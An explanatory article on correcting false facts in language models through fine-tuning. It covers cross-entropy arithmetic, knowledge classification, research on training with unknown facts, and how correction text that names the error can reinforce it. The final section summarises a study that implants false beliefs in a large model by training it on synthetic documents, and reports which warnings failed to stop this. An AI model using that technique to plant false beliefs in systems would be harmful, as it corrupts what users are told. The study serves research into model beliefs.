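# Correcting facts in language models by fine-tuning: how training can reinforce errors, and penalties on false statements

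## Facts, errors and supervised fine-tuning

A language model is a computer program that continues text. After training on a very large body of writing, it can answer questions such as who wrote a novel or which river runs through a city, but some of its answers are false. Developers can try to correct a false answer with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard method, which trains an existing model further to reproduce given target answers. SFT is simple to run, but it is easy to miss that the error has survived the training or even grown stronger, or that the model has lost facts it had right. Some researchers have responded with penalties that lower the model's confidence in particular false statements. Whether such a penalty is worth having depends on what SFT alone does to a wrong answer.

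### Two meanings of hallucination

A fluent false statement from a language model is usually called a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the term in this broad sense in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They attribute such errors partly to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. If a fifth of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, they expect the model to give false answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions.

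Work on fine-tuning often uses "hallucination" in a narrower sense. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) counts only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, which excludes errors it already made. Suppose a model used to name Sydney as the capital of Australia and Wellington as the capital of New Zealand. After fine-tuning, it answers correctly for Australia but names Auckland as the capital of New Zealand. The total number of errors is unchanged, but hallucinations in the narrow sense have gone up by one. Fine-tuning can therefore increase hallucinations in this sense even when the total number of errors falls.

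Other classifications overlap with this one. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) makes the common distinction between statements that conflict with the input, such as a summary that misreports an article, and statements that contradict real-world facts. Correcting facts concerns only the second kind. Kalai and colleagues also mention a definition of hallucination as output grounded in neither the training data nor the prompt. That definition suits the present subject badly because it excludes popular mistakes that a model faithfully repeats from its training data.

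### Tokens and next-token probabilities

Before a model processes any text, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens: whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model computes one number for every token in that vocabulary, its logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. With z_k for the logit of token k, the probability of that token is

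p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Only differences between logits matter. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against every other token by about 2.7.

To produce an answer, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position. It can either always pick the most likely token (greedy decoding) or pick one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

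Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 0.60, Canberra 0.30, Melbourne 0.06 and everything else 0.04. These numbers are invented and treat each city as a single token, which a real tokeniser might not do. The model always answers Sydney under greedy decoding, but if its answer is drawn at random from these probabilities, it is right three times in ten on average. A developer who asked the question only once would learn little about whether the model was always wrong or sometimes right.

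### What fine-tuning trains

An SFT dataset consists of prompts paired with target answers, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra." During training, the model assigns probabilities for the first token of the answer given the prompt alone, for the second given the prompt plus "The", and so on. The earlier tokens always come from the target answer, even if the model would have chosen different ones. This method, called teacher forcing, appeals to developers largely because it lets them train on every position of an answer in a single pass.

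When a model is in use, nobody supplies the correct beginning of an answer. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the model continues from its own output, so an early error changes the context for everything after it. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. Small error rates also add up. A model that picks each token correctly 99% of the time, independently, completes a 100-token answer without an error in only about 37% of cases. With a factual correction, the model may never reach the position it was trained on. If it opens its reply with "Sydney, on the south-east coast, is", what it learned to put after "The capital of Australia is" may be of little use.

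The quantity that SFT reduces is the cross-entropy loss, minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the target token, averaged over the T tokens of the answer:

L = −(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | prompt, y_1 … y_{t−1})

At the position where Canberra is the target, the example model's loss is −log 0.30, or about 1.20. The loss would be zero if the model had given Canberra a probability of 1.

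### Three tasks that share one training example

The question and answer used for fine-tuning are the same whether the model was never trained on the fact, has learned a different answer, or has learned the right answer but fails to produce it. Training needs to do something different in each case.

A fact is unknown to a model if the model does not produce it under any of the prompts used to test it. Fine-tuning then has to add the fact, such as the winner of last month's election. There is no old answer to replace, but learning the new one can disturb others. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use separate sets of questions to measure whether the model has learned the format of the task, acquired the new facts, and kept old facts on which it received no training.

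*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it is harder to replace a memorised error, meaning a specific false answer that the model gives consistently and with high probability. The researchers trained models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. When the later facts were new, the models kept most of their earlier knowledge. When the later facts contradicted what the models had learned, training also damaged knowledge of unrelated facts, and full fine-tuning needed twice as many passes through the data to learn them. The models were GPT-2 and GPT-J, both small and old, and a thousand contradictions at once is far more than a correction to one capital city. The contradicting statements also came from a dataset that pairs facts with counterfactual versions, so the experiment measures the effect of contradiction in general, not of correcting errors.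 The results are still a reason to report additions and replacements separately.

The third task is getting the model to recall facts it has already encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it in its original setting, for instance by completing the passage from just before the answer. It counted as recalled only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction (which band first played at this club, and at which club did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of those when answering without reasoning first. The recall test is strict, since failing in one direction counts as failing to recall the fact, and facts from Wikipedia are probably among the easiest to encode.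 But the gap is wide, and letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly.

Such failures often occur at the start of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers have two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Because the cue gives away part of the answer, the researchers do not take a successful cue as proof that the model held the fact. However, the models' own sampled reasoning also solved most of the errors that the cue corrected, and random first tokens lowered accuracy. The cue corrected about two-thirds of errors when the correct first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when it had ranked below the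 thousandth. In an extreme case, *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a model that ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but failed to generate it in 1,000 attempts.

Based on these findings, the Australian example looks more like the third task than the first, because Canberra is the model's second choice. It also partly fits the second task, because the model gives Sydney a much higher probability. One set of probabilities from one prompt is not enough to determine which task the example fits.

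### One training step on the Australian example

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each logit changes. For cross-entropy the gradient is very simple. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write it as the model's probability for a token minus the probability that the target assigns to it. Ordinary SFT assigns 1 to the target token and 0 to all the rest, so the gradient is

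- p − 1 for the target token, which is negative, so that a step against the gradient raises its logit;
- p for every other token, which is positive, so that the step lowers its logit.

The push on a wrong token therefore equals the probability that the model currently gives it, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) states explicitly. Sydney, at 0.60, gets ten times the push that Melbourne gets. Only Canberra's probability appears in the loss, but the other tokens are affected because the softmax denominator includes every token's logit and the probabilities must sum to one. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes cross-entropy as implicitly suppressing the other tokens.

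A step of size 1 subtracts the gradient from each logit. Canberra's logit rises by 0.70 and Sydney's falls by 0.60, while the other two barely move. Running the softmax again gives the new probabilities. (The calculation treats "all else" as if it were one token; spreading it over many would change only the third decimal place.)

| Token | Before | Gradient | After one step | After a second step |
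|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.600 | +0.60 | 0.320 | 0.192 |
| Canberra | 0.300 | −0.70 | 0.587 | 0.735 |
| Melbourne | 0.060 | +0.06 | 0.055 | 0.043 |
| All else | 0.040 | +0.04 | 0.037 | 0.030 |

One step has reversed the order. The loss has fallen from 1.20 to 0.53, and Sydney's probability has fallen by nearly half, although the loss has no term for Sydney.

A more confident error takes longer to correct. If the model had started with 0.98 on Sydney and 0.01 on Canberra, the same step would leave Sydney at about 0.91 and Canberra at 0.07. The remaining tokens would also gain, from a total of 0.01 to about 0.02. A cross-entropy step can therefore raise the probability of some wrong answers, but it always lowers that of the most likely one, because no other logit falls as far.

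### What is left for a penalty to do

At the exact position trained, SFT pushes the wrong answer down as well as pushing the right one up. A separate penalty there, such as unlikelihood loss (minus the log of one minus the probability of the unwanted token), pushes in the same direction. It may push harder, but so would a larger SFT step, so the case for the penalty has to rest on something other than its strength.

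The error may persist in other contexts. The calculation above moved the logits directly, whereas real training changes the model's weights, which all contexts share. A change made for one question can affect unrelated questions, or fail to affect the ones that matter. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), studies this in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. While SFT raised the probability of a target response, the probability of rewordings rose at first and later fell. Responses to other prompts in the training set kept becoming more probable throughout, even when paired with a prompt they didn't answer. The data were dialogues, not factual questions, and Ren offers the link to hallucination as a hypothesis. Still, the results show why good performance on the trained question is weak evidence that the error is fixed elsewhere. A model can answer Canberra to that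 question and still place the Australian parliament in Sydney. A penalty on Sydney also acts through the shared weights, so it can make the model less likely to answer Sydney to the many questions where that is correct.

The training answers may also be false. If the dataset gives Sydney as the capital, then by the same arithmetic one step raises Sydney's probability from 0.60 to 0.74 and lowers Canberra's from 0.30 to 0.18. SFT itself reinforces the error here, and SFT alone cannot counteract this, but a term that weakens or opposes it at the doubtful token can.

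Sometimes nobody involved knows whether a claim is true. For example, a developer may have good reason to doubt a date in a training answer without knowing the correct one. Cross-entropy training needs a target token whose probability it can raise. A penalty can lower the probability of the doubtful token without such a target, but it doesn't determine what the model will say instead.

The first step is to find out which of these situations applies by checking what the model knows under more than one prompt. The second is to write the training text, which can itself repeat the error, and to choose target answers that the model can already support. The choice of loss comes only after these steps. The options are plain cross-entropy, a penalty on a known false answer or on doubtful tokens, and preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to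 the worse. The remaining steps are to protect the facts that the model had right and to test the correction in free generation, on questions that the training did not include.

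## Checking what the model knows, and what training on unknown facts does

A developer who wants to correct a model usually starts with a list of questions and true answers. The developer needs to sort the list before training, because one example may strengthen a fact the model half knows, while another may damage facts it knew well.

### The SLiCK procedure

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a sorting procedure that later studies have reused. They applied it to PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google model. They used the base version, which was not trained to follow instructions and only continues text. To get short answers from it, they wrote few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved questions before the new one. For instance, they listed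 four other people with their occupations before asking what kind of work Ron Konopka does.

The choice of those four people affects the answer, so the researchers drew ten different sets of examples. For each fact, they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per set, which gave 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers in total. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Sampling divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so values below 1 shift probability towards tokens that were already likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares every token's probability and rescales the results to sum to one.

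The class of a fact then depends on which of the 170 answers match the reference answer exactly:

| Class | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | Founder of Science of Mind: Ernest Holmes every time |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | Capital of Toledo District: sometimes Punta Gorda (correct), sometimes Belmopan |
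| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | Scott McGrew's work: greedy answers include film director and actor; some samples give journalist (correct) |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Location of Benedict: Louisiana, New Mexico, Texas, never Hubbard County (correct) |

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions built from entries in the Wikidata database. About a third of its facts were Unknown to PaLM 2-S and about a quarter were HighlyKnown, but the shares varied widely by topic. For example, 61% of the facts about capitals were HighlyKnown, compared with only 5% of those about birthplaces.

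There is no independent record of what a model knows, so the researchers checked their classes against the model's answers after fine-tuning on other facts. It answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, which suggests that few of them had been hidden knowledge that training could easily bring out. With fewer than ten prompts, the Unknown class included more facts that the model could later answer, so repeated prompting is worth the extra computation. The whole dataset took more than 15 million answers, but a list of a thousand corrections would need only 170,000 short ones. Kaplan and colleagues use 20 prompts with three examples each.

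### Sorting the Australian example

Suppose that all ten prompts give Sydney a probability of 0.60 and Canberra 0.30, as in the earlier example. All ten greedy answers are Sydney, so the fact cannot be HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown. At a temperature of 0.5, Canberra's probability becomes 0.30² divided by the sum of all the squared probabilities, or about 0.20. About 32 of the 160 samples should therefore be Canberra, which makes the fact WeaklyKnown. If the examples in just one prompt made Canberra the most probable answer, the fact would be MaybeKnown.

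The result changes if the model is more confident in its error, giving Sydney a probability of 0.98 and Canberra 0.01. Squaring leaves Canberra with about one chance in 10,000 per sample, and the chance that it appears at least once in 160 samples is under 2%. SLiCK would almost certainly class the fact as Unknown. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would have given Canberra an 80% chance of appearing at least once, which would make the fact WeaklyKnown. So whether a fact is classed as WeaklyKnown or Unknown depends partly on the sampling temperature the experimenter chose.

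### What the Unknown class hides

SLiCK gives the same label to a model that answers Sydney 170 times and a model that names a different wrong city each time, because it compares each answer with the truth and ignores whether the wrong answers agree. The first model has memorised an error, which experiments by Clemente and colleagues suggest will be harder to correct. Separating the two cases takes almost no extra work because the wrong answers are already recorded. A developer can count how many agree and put facts with one dominant wrong answer in a separate class.

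This precaution still seems necessary with larger models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. It calls an error self-consistent when the greedy answer and 15 samples all give the same wrong answer in meaning. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors held steady or became slightly more common. Self-consistent errors also tended to be specific to one model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on under 10% of the questions that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model consistently got wrong.

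The Unknown class can also contain facts that the model has encoded. In the extreme case from *Inside-Out*, which occurred on about 9% of some 1,700 questions, the model ranked a correct answer first but never generated it. SLiCK takes far fewer samples and would miss these facts. Because it requires an exact match, it would also miss a fact if the model always wrote "NYC" where the reference answer is "New York City". Gekhman and colleagues inspected 100 answers that this rule had rejected and found that ten were paraphrases or differed only in how specific they were. SLiCK also varies the solved examples but keeps one wording of each question, so it can't detect a fact that the model recalls only when the question is worded differently or asked in the opposite direction.

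Most of the evidence on what training on unknown facts does nevertheless rests on this label or a close relative of it.

### Fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues built SLiCK to test the common suspicion that training a model on answers with no basis in what it already knows teaches it to make answers up. Each of their training sets had 6,142 questions about the same 12 relations, such as birthplace or record label, in the same mix, but the share of Unknown facts varied. No person or thing named in the training questions or answers appeared in the test set. Training therefore could not teach the model the Unknown test facts, and a fall in the test score had to come mostly from wrong answers about facts the model had known, which is hallucination in the narrow sense.

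They trained the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time it reproduced every training answer. It learned the Known facts much sooner than the Unknown ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the Known examples but a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Stopping at this peak is called early stopping.

The drop in accuracy from continued training is clearest in the runs that used a single class of training facts, shown here beside a run with the dataset's natural mix. All figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

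| Training facts | All test facts, early stop | All test facts, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test facts, early stop | HighlyKnown test facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 epochs on Unknown facts, the model failed on more than 40% of the questions it had previously answered correctly under every prompt. Training on HighlyKnown facts did not cause this harm, but training on MaybeKnown facts gave better results overall because it raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test facts from 60% to 70%. Training on MaybeKnown facts evidently helps a model produce other facts of that kind, which matters when choosing training answers.

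To test whether scores fell only because sets with more Unknown facts had fewer useful ones, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each mixed set and trained again on the rest. The deletion made almost no difference when training stopped early. After 50 epochs, models trained on the reduced sets scored clearly higher, by a margin that grew with the share of Unknown examples in the original set. Unknown examples were therefore nearly harmless until the model learned them.

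A straight line summarises the trend, where K and U are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned and N is the size of the training set:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K/N − 8.3 × U/N

The line accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across epochs and training sets. It predicts 44.2% accuracy for a fully learned set of Known facts and 36.4% for a set that is half Unknown. The half-Unknown set reached 38.8%, so the line is only a rough guide. Accuracy also fell on seven relations that were absent from training, by at most about 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained relations. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places can make a model worse at saying who founded a company.

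The researchers also tried replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". With the half-Unknown training set, this raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer to 61.8%, and accuracy stayed there through all 50 epochs. But the model answered only 59% of the questions at the early stop. Of all the questions, it answered about 36% correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% for the model trained on the true answers. For a developer who mainly fears false statements, the large drop in wrong answers is worth the smaller loss of correct ones. But this method doesn't correct anything, because the model still lacks the facts it declines to state.

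The experiment used one model and short answers, and it leaves open whether the lost facts had gone from the model's weights or had only become harder to produce. It also does not separate correcting a wrong answer from adding a new fact. The researchers avoided invented facts because a false birthplace for Barack Obama, for example, would overwrite something the model knew instead of adding something new. But the model probably already had consistent wrong answers for some of the real Unknown facts, so training on those would have meant correcting an error.

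### Default guesses on unfamiliar questions

What does a model learn from an example that it can't connect to anything? Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that it learns a good guess. When a model cannot tell which answer goes with which question, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among the questions it finds unfamiliar. Suppose that it gives the same probabilities P(y) to every such question, and let q(y) be the share of unfamiliar training examples with answer y. The average cross-entropy loss is then

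−Σ_y q(y) log P(y)

and it is lowest when P equals q. Kang and colleagues predict that the model will fall back on this distribution when it meets unfamiliar questions after training.

They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. They scored a question as more unfamiliar the less probability the untuned model gave to the right letter. They trained one copy of the model on questions whose correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. For a second copy, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the familiar questions still used all four letters. Both trained models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards an even split between B and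 C. When half the answers are B and half are C, an even split between those two letters gives a loss of log 2, or 0.69, per question, while an even spread over all four gives 1.39.

A second test used trivia questions with free-form answers and three ways of labelling the training data. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often instead. The third version had just as many "I don't know" labels, but the researchers assigned them at random, and the model's replies no longer depended on how familiar the question was. This control shows that the refusals in the second version came from pairing "I don't know" with unfamiliar questions, not from the number of "I don't know" labels.

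The same pattern appeared under reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers. With +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also scored −3, but declined when it scored 0.

Fine-tuning a model on a correction that its existing knowledge doesn't support therefore teaches it the fact and also trains it to answer similar questions with a specific name or date. Kang and colleagues show this second effect on questions the model could not answer anyway. Their experiments don't explain why PaLM 2-S forgot capitals and founders that it had known well.

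### Old facts lost while learning new people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, looked for this loss directly, in a setting small enough to observe closely. They trained a 44-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. They tested it with sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so the model could not answer just by repeating a memorized sentence.

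Their baseline is the loss of an ideal model that assigns each attribute value a probability equal to its overall frequency, using no information about the individual. If an attribute has 100 equally common values, that loss is log 100, or about 4.6. A model that puts 90% on one value for a person absent from training and spreads the rest evenly will usually be wrong, and its average loss is about 6.8. A loss above the baseline on such people therefore indicates unjustified confidence.

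The model became confident in its predictions about strangers as soon as it began to learn facts about the people in its training data. It was still less confident on average about strangers than about people it had learned about, so its confidence remained a partial signal of whether a person was unfamiliar. But when such a model is fine-tuned on new people, it starts with confident wrong predictions about them, which the training first has to undo.

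When the researchers fine-tuned the model on new people, accuracy on the original ones collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. Replay, which mixes biographies of the original people back into the training data, reduced the final loss and helped the model recover, but it did not prevent the early drop. Fine-tuning on people who were already in the original training data was far safer. In one version of the experiment, 8,000 people appeared often in that data and 120,000 appeared rarely. Further training on the rare group raised accuracy on it from about 50% to nearly 70%, with no sudden collapse. This fits the finding on PaLM 2-S that training on half-known facts does little harm.

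To locate the damage, Zucchet and colleagues examined the network's attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers set how much each earlier token, such as part of a person's name, contributes at the current position. The feed-forward layers between them seem to store the facts associated with each name. Attention stayed very stable during fine-tuning. A tiny network without attention, trained to associate random keys with values, showed the same collapse and the same partial recovery with replay. The researchers conclude that new entries in the store corrupt old ones. The tiny network shows that this mechanism is enough to produce the pattern, but not that it does so in a full-sized model.

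### Adding known facts late in training

Dang, Hu and colleagues reach a different diagnosis in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (November 2025). They also invented people, 3,000 of them with four attributes each, but started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an existing model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first trained it further on plain biographies of 2,000 of these people. They then wrote fine-tuning questions about half of those 2,000 and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people were unknown to the model until fine-tuning.

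A model fine-tuned only on known people gave the right birth year for 55% of the test people. When the birth-year questions in training were about unknown people instead, this fell to 25%, although the model had learned the test people's birth years beforehand. Accuracy on the other attributes barely changed. On average across the four attributes, training on unknown people for one attribute cut accuracy on that attribute by more than half. The equivalent loss on real facts from EntityQuestions was about 37%. For invented people, the loss was larger in bigger models, at 81% with 8 billion parameters and 74% with 32 billion, so the effect isn't confined to very small models.

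Accuracy depended on how the unknown facts were distributed as well as how many there were. When the training data still included some known examples of the same attribute, accuracy declined slowly at first and dropped sharply only once unknown facts dominated. Even a few unknown facts reduced accuracy severely if there were no such examples. A file of corrected capitals with no other capitals in it is close to this worse case.

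The losses also depended more on wording than on meaning. On questions that needed a step of reasoning, training on unknown people cut accuracy by about 26% on the trained task. The loss was about 17% on questions that looked similar but asked something else, such as whether a birth year was even instead of odd, and only about 7% when the researchers asked the original question in quite different words. A test that rewords every question could therefore miss much of the loss.

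Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention. Models trained on more unknown facts gave less weight to the person's name when producing the answer, and their accuracy also fell. This is a correlation, so the researchers added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it was before training. Accuracy improved considerably on the affected attribute and on real-world questions. On the real-world questions, however, attention to the names fell even further, which seems to conflict with the claim that this attention drives accuracy. The researchers reply that training on known facts normally raises attention to names and that the penalty blocks the rise.

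Their remedy, KnownPatch, puts all the unknown facts first and uses known facts for the last 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data. With 20%, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on real-world questions slightly exceeded it. Training on the same data in shuffled order gave worse results, even when known facts made up only 5%. The patch also helped with attributes it did not include. But these tests use facts that the model knew before fine-tuning, so they don't measure how many of the newly taught facts the model retains after the patch, which is equally important when the goal is to correct facts.

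### Which explanation fits

Gekhman and colleagues describe a habit of answering without support, and Kang and colleagues specify which answers it would produce. Neither account shows what happens to facts the model already had. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the damage to corruption of the stored facts, while Dang and colleagues attribute it to disrupted access to them.

KnownPatch gives some evidence, at least in its own setting, that the model loses access to facts rather than having them erased. The people in its test set never appeared during fine-tuning, so the late examples could not have retaught their birth years. If those facts had been erased, training on other people should not have brought them back. Replay in the smaller experiment cannot distinguish lost access from erasure, because it showed the model the same people whose facts it had forgotten.

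The findings on attention may conflict less than they seem to. Zucchet and colleagues followed one model over time and saw little change. Dang and colleagues compared their models with one trained on known facts, whose attention to names had risen, so attention that stayed level would count as a decline. The smaller experiment also kept the same kind of text throughout, while the larger one moved from biographies to questions, so both mechanisms could be real.

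The studies also disagree about timing. Early stopping protected PaLM 2-S well, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about half its accuracy on the affected attribute after a single epoch. One likely reason is that the models had learned the tested facts to different degrees. At the early stop, PaLM 2-S remained accurate on HighlyKnown facts even when every training fact was Unknown, but its accuracy on MaybeKnown facts was 53%, compared with 68% after training on the natural mix. The invented biographies were probably closer to half-known, since the comparison model got only about half of them right. Developers who rely on early stopping should therefore check accuracy on half-known facts as well as the best-known ones.

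The PaLM 2-S and Llama 2 results come from real questions, but each comes from a single model that is now old. Zucchet and colleagues used only synthetic biographies and a tiny model. Most of Dang and colleagues' detailed findings come from synthetic data and a small model, but they repeated the main ones on real facts or larger models. Kaplan and colleagues have since tested interference between facts as a cause and self-distillation as a protection, and other researchers have filtered the training data by how familiar the facts are to the model.

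None of these four experiments separately tests a model that starts with a firm wrong answer. They show that adding unsupported facts can do harm, and replacing a memorised error could well do more.

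## Writing the correction: training text that repeats the error

SFT trains a model to predict each token of an answer, so the correction "The capital of Australia is not Sydney but Canberra" makes "Sydney" a training target. Developers may well write training answers this way, since people often correct a mistake by naming it, and the sentence is true and rejects the model's error.

### The loss token by token

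Suppose that the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and that each of the answer's nine words is one token. The loss is then the average of nine terms. The first five ("The capital of Australia is") only train the model to open its answer this way. The other four are:

| Text before the target | Target | Effect on the cities' logits |
|---|---|---|
| … is | not | Lowers Sydney and Canberra |
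| … is not | Sydney | Raises Sydney, lowers Canberra |
| … is not Sydney | but | Almost none |
| … is not Sydney but | Canberra | Raises Canberra |

Canberra is a target only after the words "not Sydney but", which a user who asks the question directly doesn't supply. With enough training, the model will produce those words itself in response to the training question, so a test that repeats the question will make the correction look perfect. But if a user wants a one-word answer, or asks the model to fill in a table cell beside "Capital", the model has to name a city immediately, and none of the nine terms trains it to name Canberra there.

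The term that trains Canberra is also weak, because the preceding words already make Canberra likely. In the earlier example, the model gave Sydney a probability of 0.60 and Canberra 0.30. If "not Sydney but" rules out Sydney and leaves the other probabilities in proportion, Canberra gets 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The push on its logit is then 0.25, compared with 0.70 when Canberra directly follows "is".

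This is a known weakness of teacher forcing. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a path-finding puzzle devised by Bachmann and Nagarajan. Several branches leave a starting point, and only one reaches the goal. The first step is hard, but once the training text has supplied it, the model can predict every later step by following the branch. Models trained the ordinary way found the whole path 50%, 20% and 5% of the time with 2, 5 and 20 branches, no better than guessing the first step. When the researchers inserted a stretch of the later path before the hard step in the training text, the models solved all three versions. The puzzle involves no stored facts, but the result shows that rearranging the training text can fix a failure that more training on the original text does not.

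### How the false name leaks into the plain question

A model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. It also has an output vector w for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of the two:

z_Sydney = w_Sydney · h

The model uses the same output vector for "Sydney" in every context, although the hidden vector changes. Training that changes the output vector in one context therefore also changes Sydney's logit in others.

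Let h_plain be the hidden vector after "The capital of Australia is" and h_neg the one after "The capital of Australia is not". Suppose that both have length 1 and that their dot product, which measures how similar they are, is 0.9. Suppose also that the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.5 after "is not". The gradient of the loss with respect to Sydney's output vector is (0.5 − 1) h_neg, so a step of size 1 adds 0.5 h_neg to that vector. Sydney's logit then changes as follows:

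- after "is not", by 0.5 × (h_neg · h_neg) = 0.50;
- after "is", by 0.5 × (h_neg · h_plain) = 0.45.

Nine-tenths of the effect reaches the plain question. On its own, this step would raise Sydney's probability there from 0.60 to 0.70.

The terms for "not" and Canberra also affect the plain question. To add them up, suppose that Canberra has a probability of 0.25 after "is not", and that the context "is not Sydney but" is also 0.9 similar to the plain one. Taking every term from the starting probabilities gives these changes in the two logits after "is":

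| Target | Sydney | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| not | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Sydney | +0.45 | −0.225 |
| Canberra (after "not Sydney but") | about 0 | +0.225 |
| Total for the negated sentence | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| For comparison: Canberra directly after "is" | −0.60 | +0.70 |

The negated sentence lowers both logits but lowers Canberra's more, so the odds of Sydney against Canberra rise from 2:1 to 2.32:1. Training on "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would have cut them to 0.55:1. With these probabilities, the negated sentence would slightly favour Canberra if the similarity between the contexts were below 0.6, but still much less than the plain sentence would.

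This picture is simplified, because real training also changes the hidden vectors. A model can lower its loss by learning to move the vectors for "is" and "is not" further apart, so how much training on one affects the other has to be measured in trained models.

### Negated sentences and documents with warnings

Kassner and Schütze reported in 2020 that BERT and other models of the time completed "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" in much the same way. Putting a wrong word before the sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can", also made the models more likely to repeat that word. Those models were small by present standards, and current ones have little trouble with sentences this simple. But a model that can recognise a statement as false when asked about it may still learn the false claim by training on it.

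Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with explicit warnings in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how to make models adopt false claims. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, such as invented news articles and textbook pages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from conceivable events to egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. In one set of runs, every synthetic document opened with a notice that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. In another set, the notice also listed which parts were false.

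The notices weakened the model's acceptance of the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The model could process the notices, since when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it cited the notice and labeled them false. Making the notice more conspicuous didn't help, even when it described the page as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". Moving the notices into conversations between a user and an assistant didn't help either.

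A different instruction did work. The researchers put the false story in the system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes a conversation, and told the model to pretend that it was true. They then trained it on conversations in which the assistant played along. When they removed the instruction at test time, the model no longer accepted the claims. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents only partly protected the model. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the conversations trained a role-playing mode without changing the model's ordinary answers. A simpler explanation is that a model told to pretend already gives the false words a high probability, so the gradient is small and training changes little. This can't fully explain the result, because the longer warnings also summarised the false claims and the model still came to accept them.

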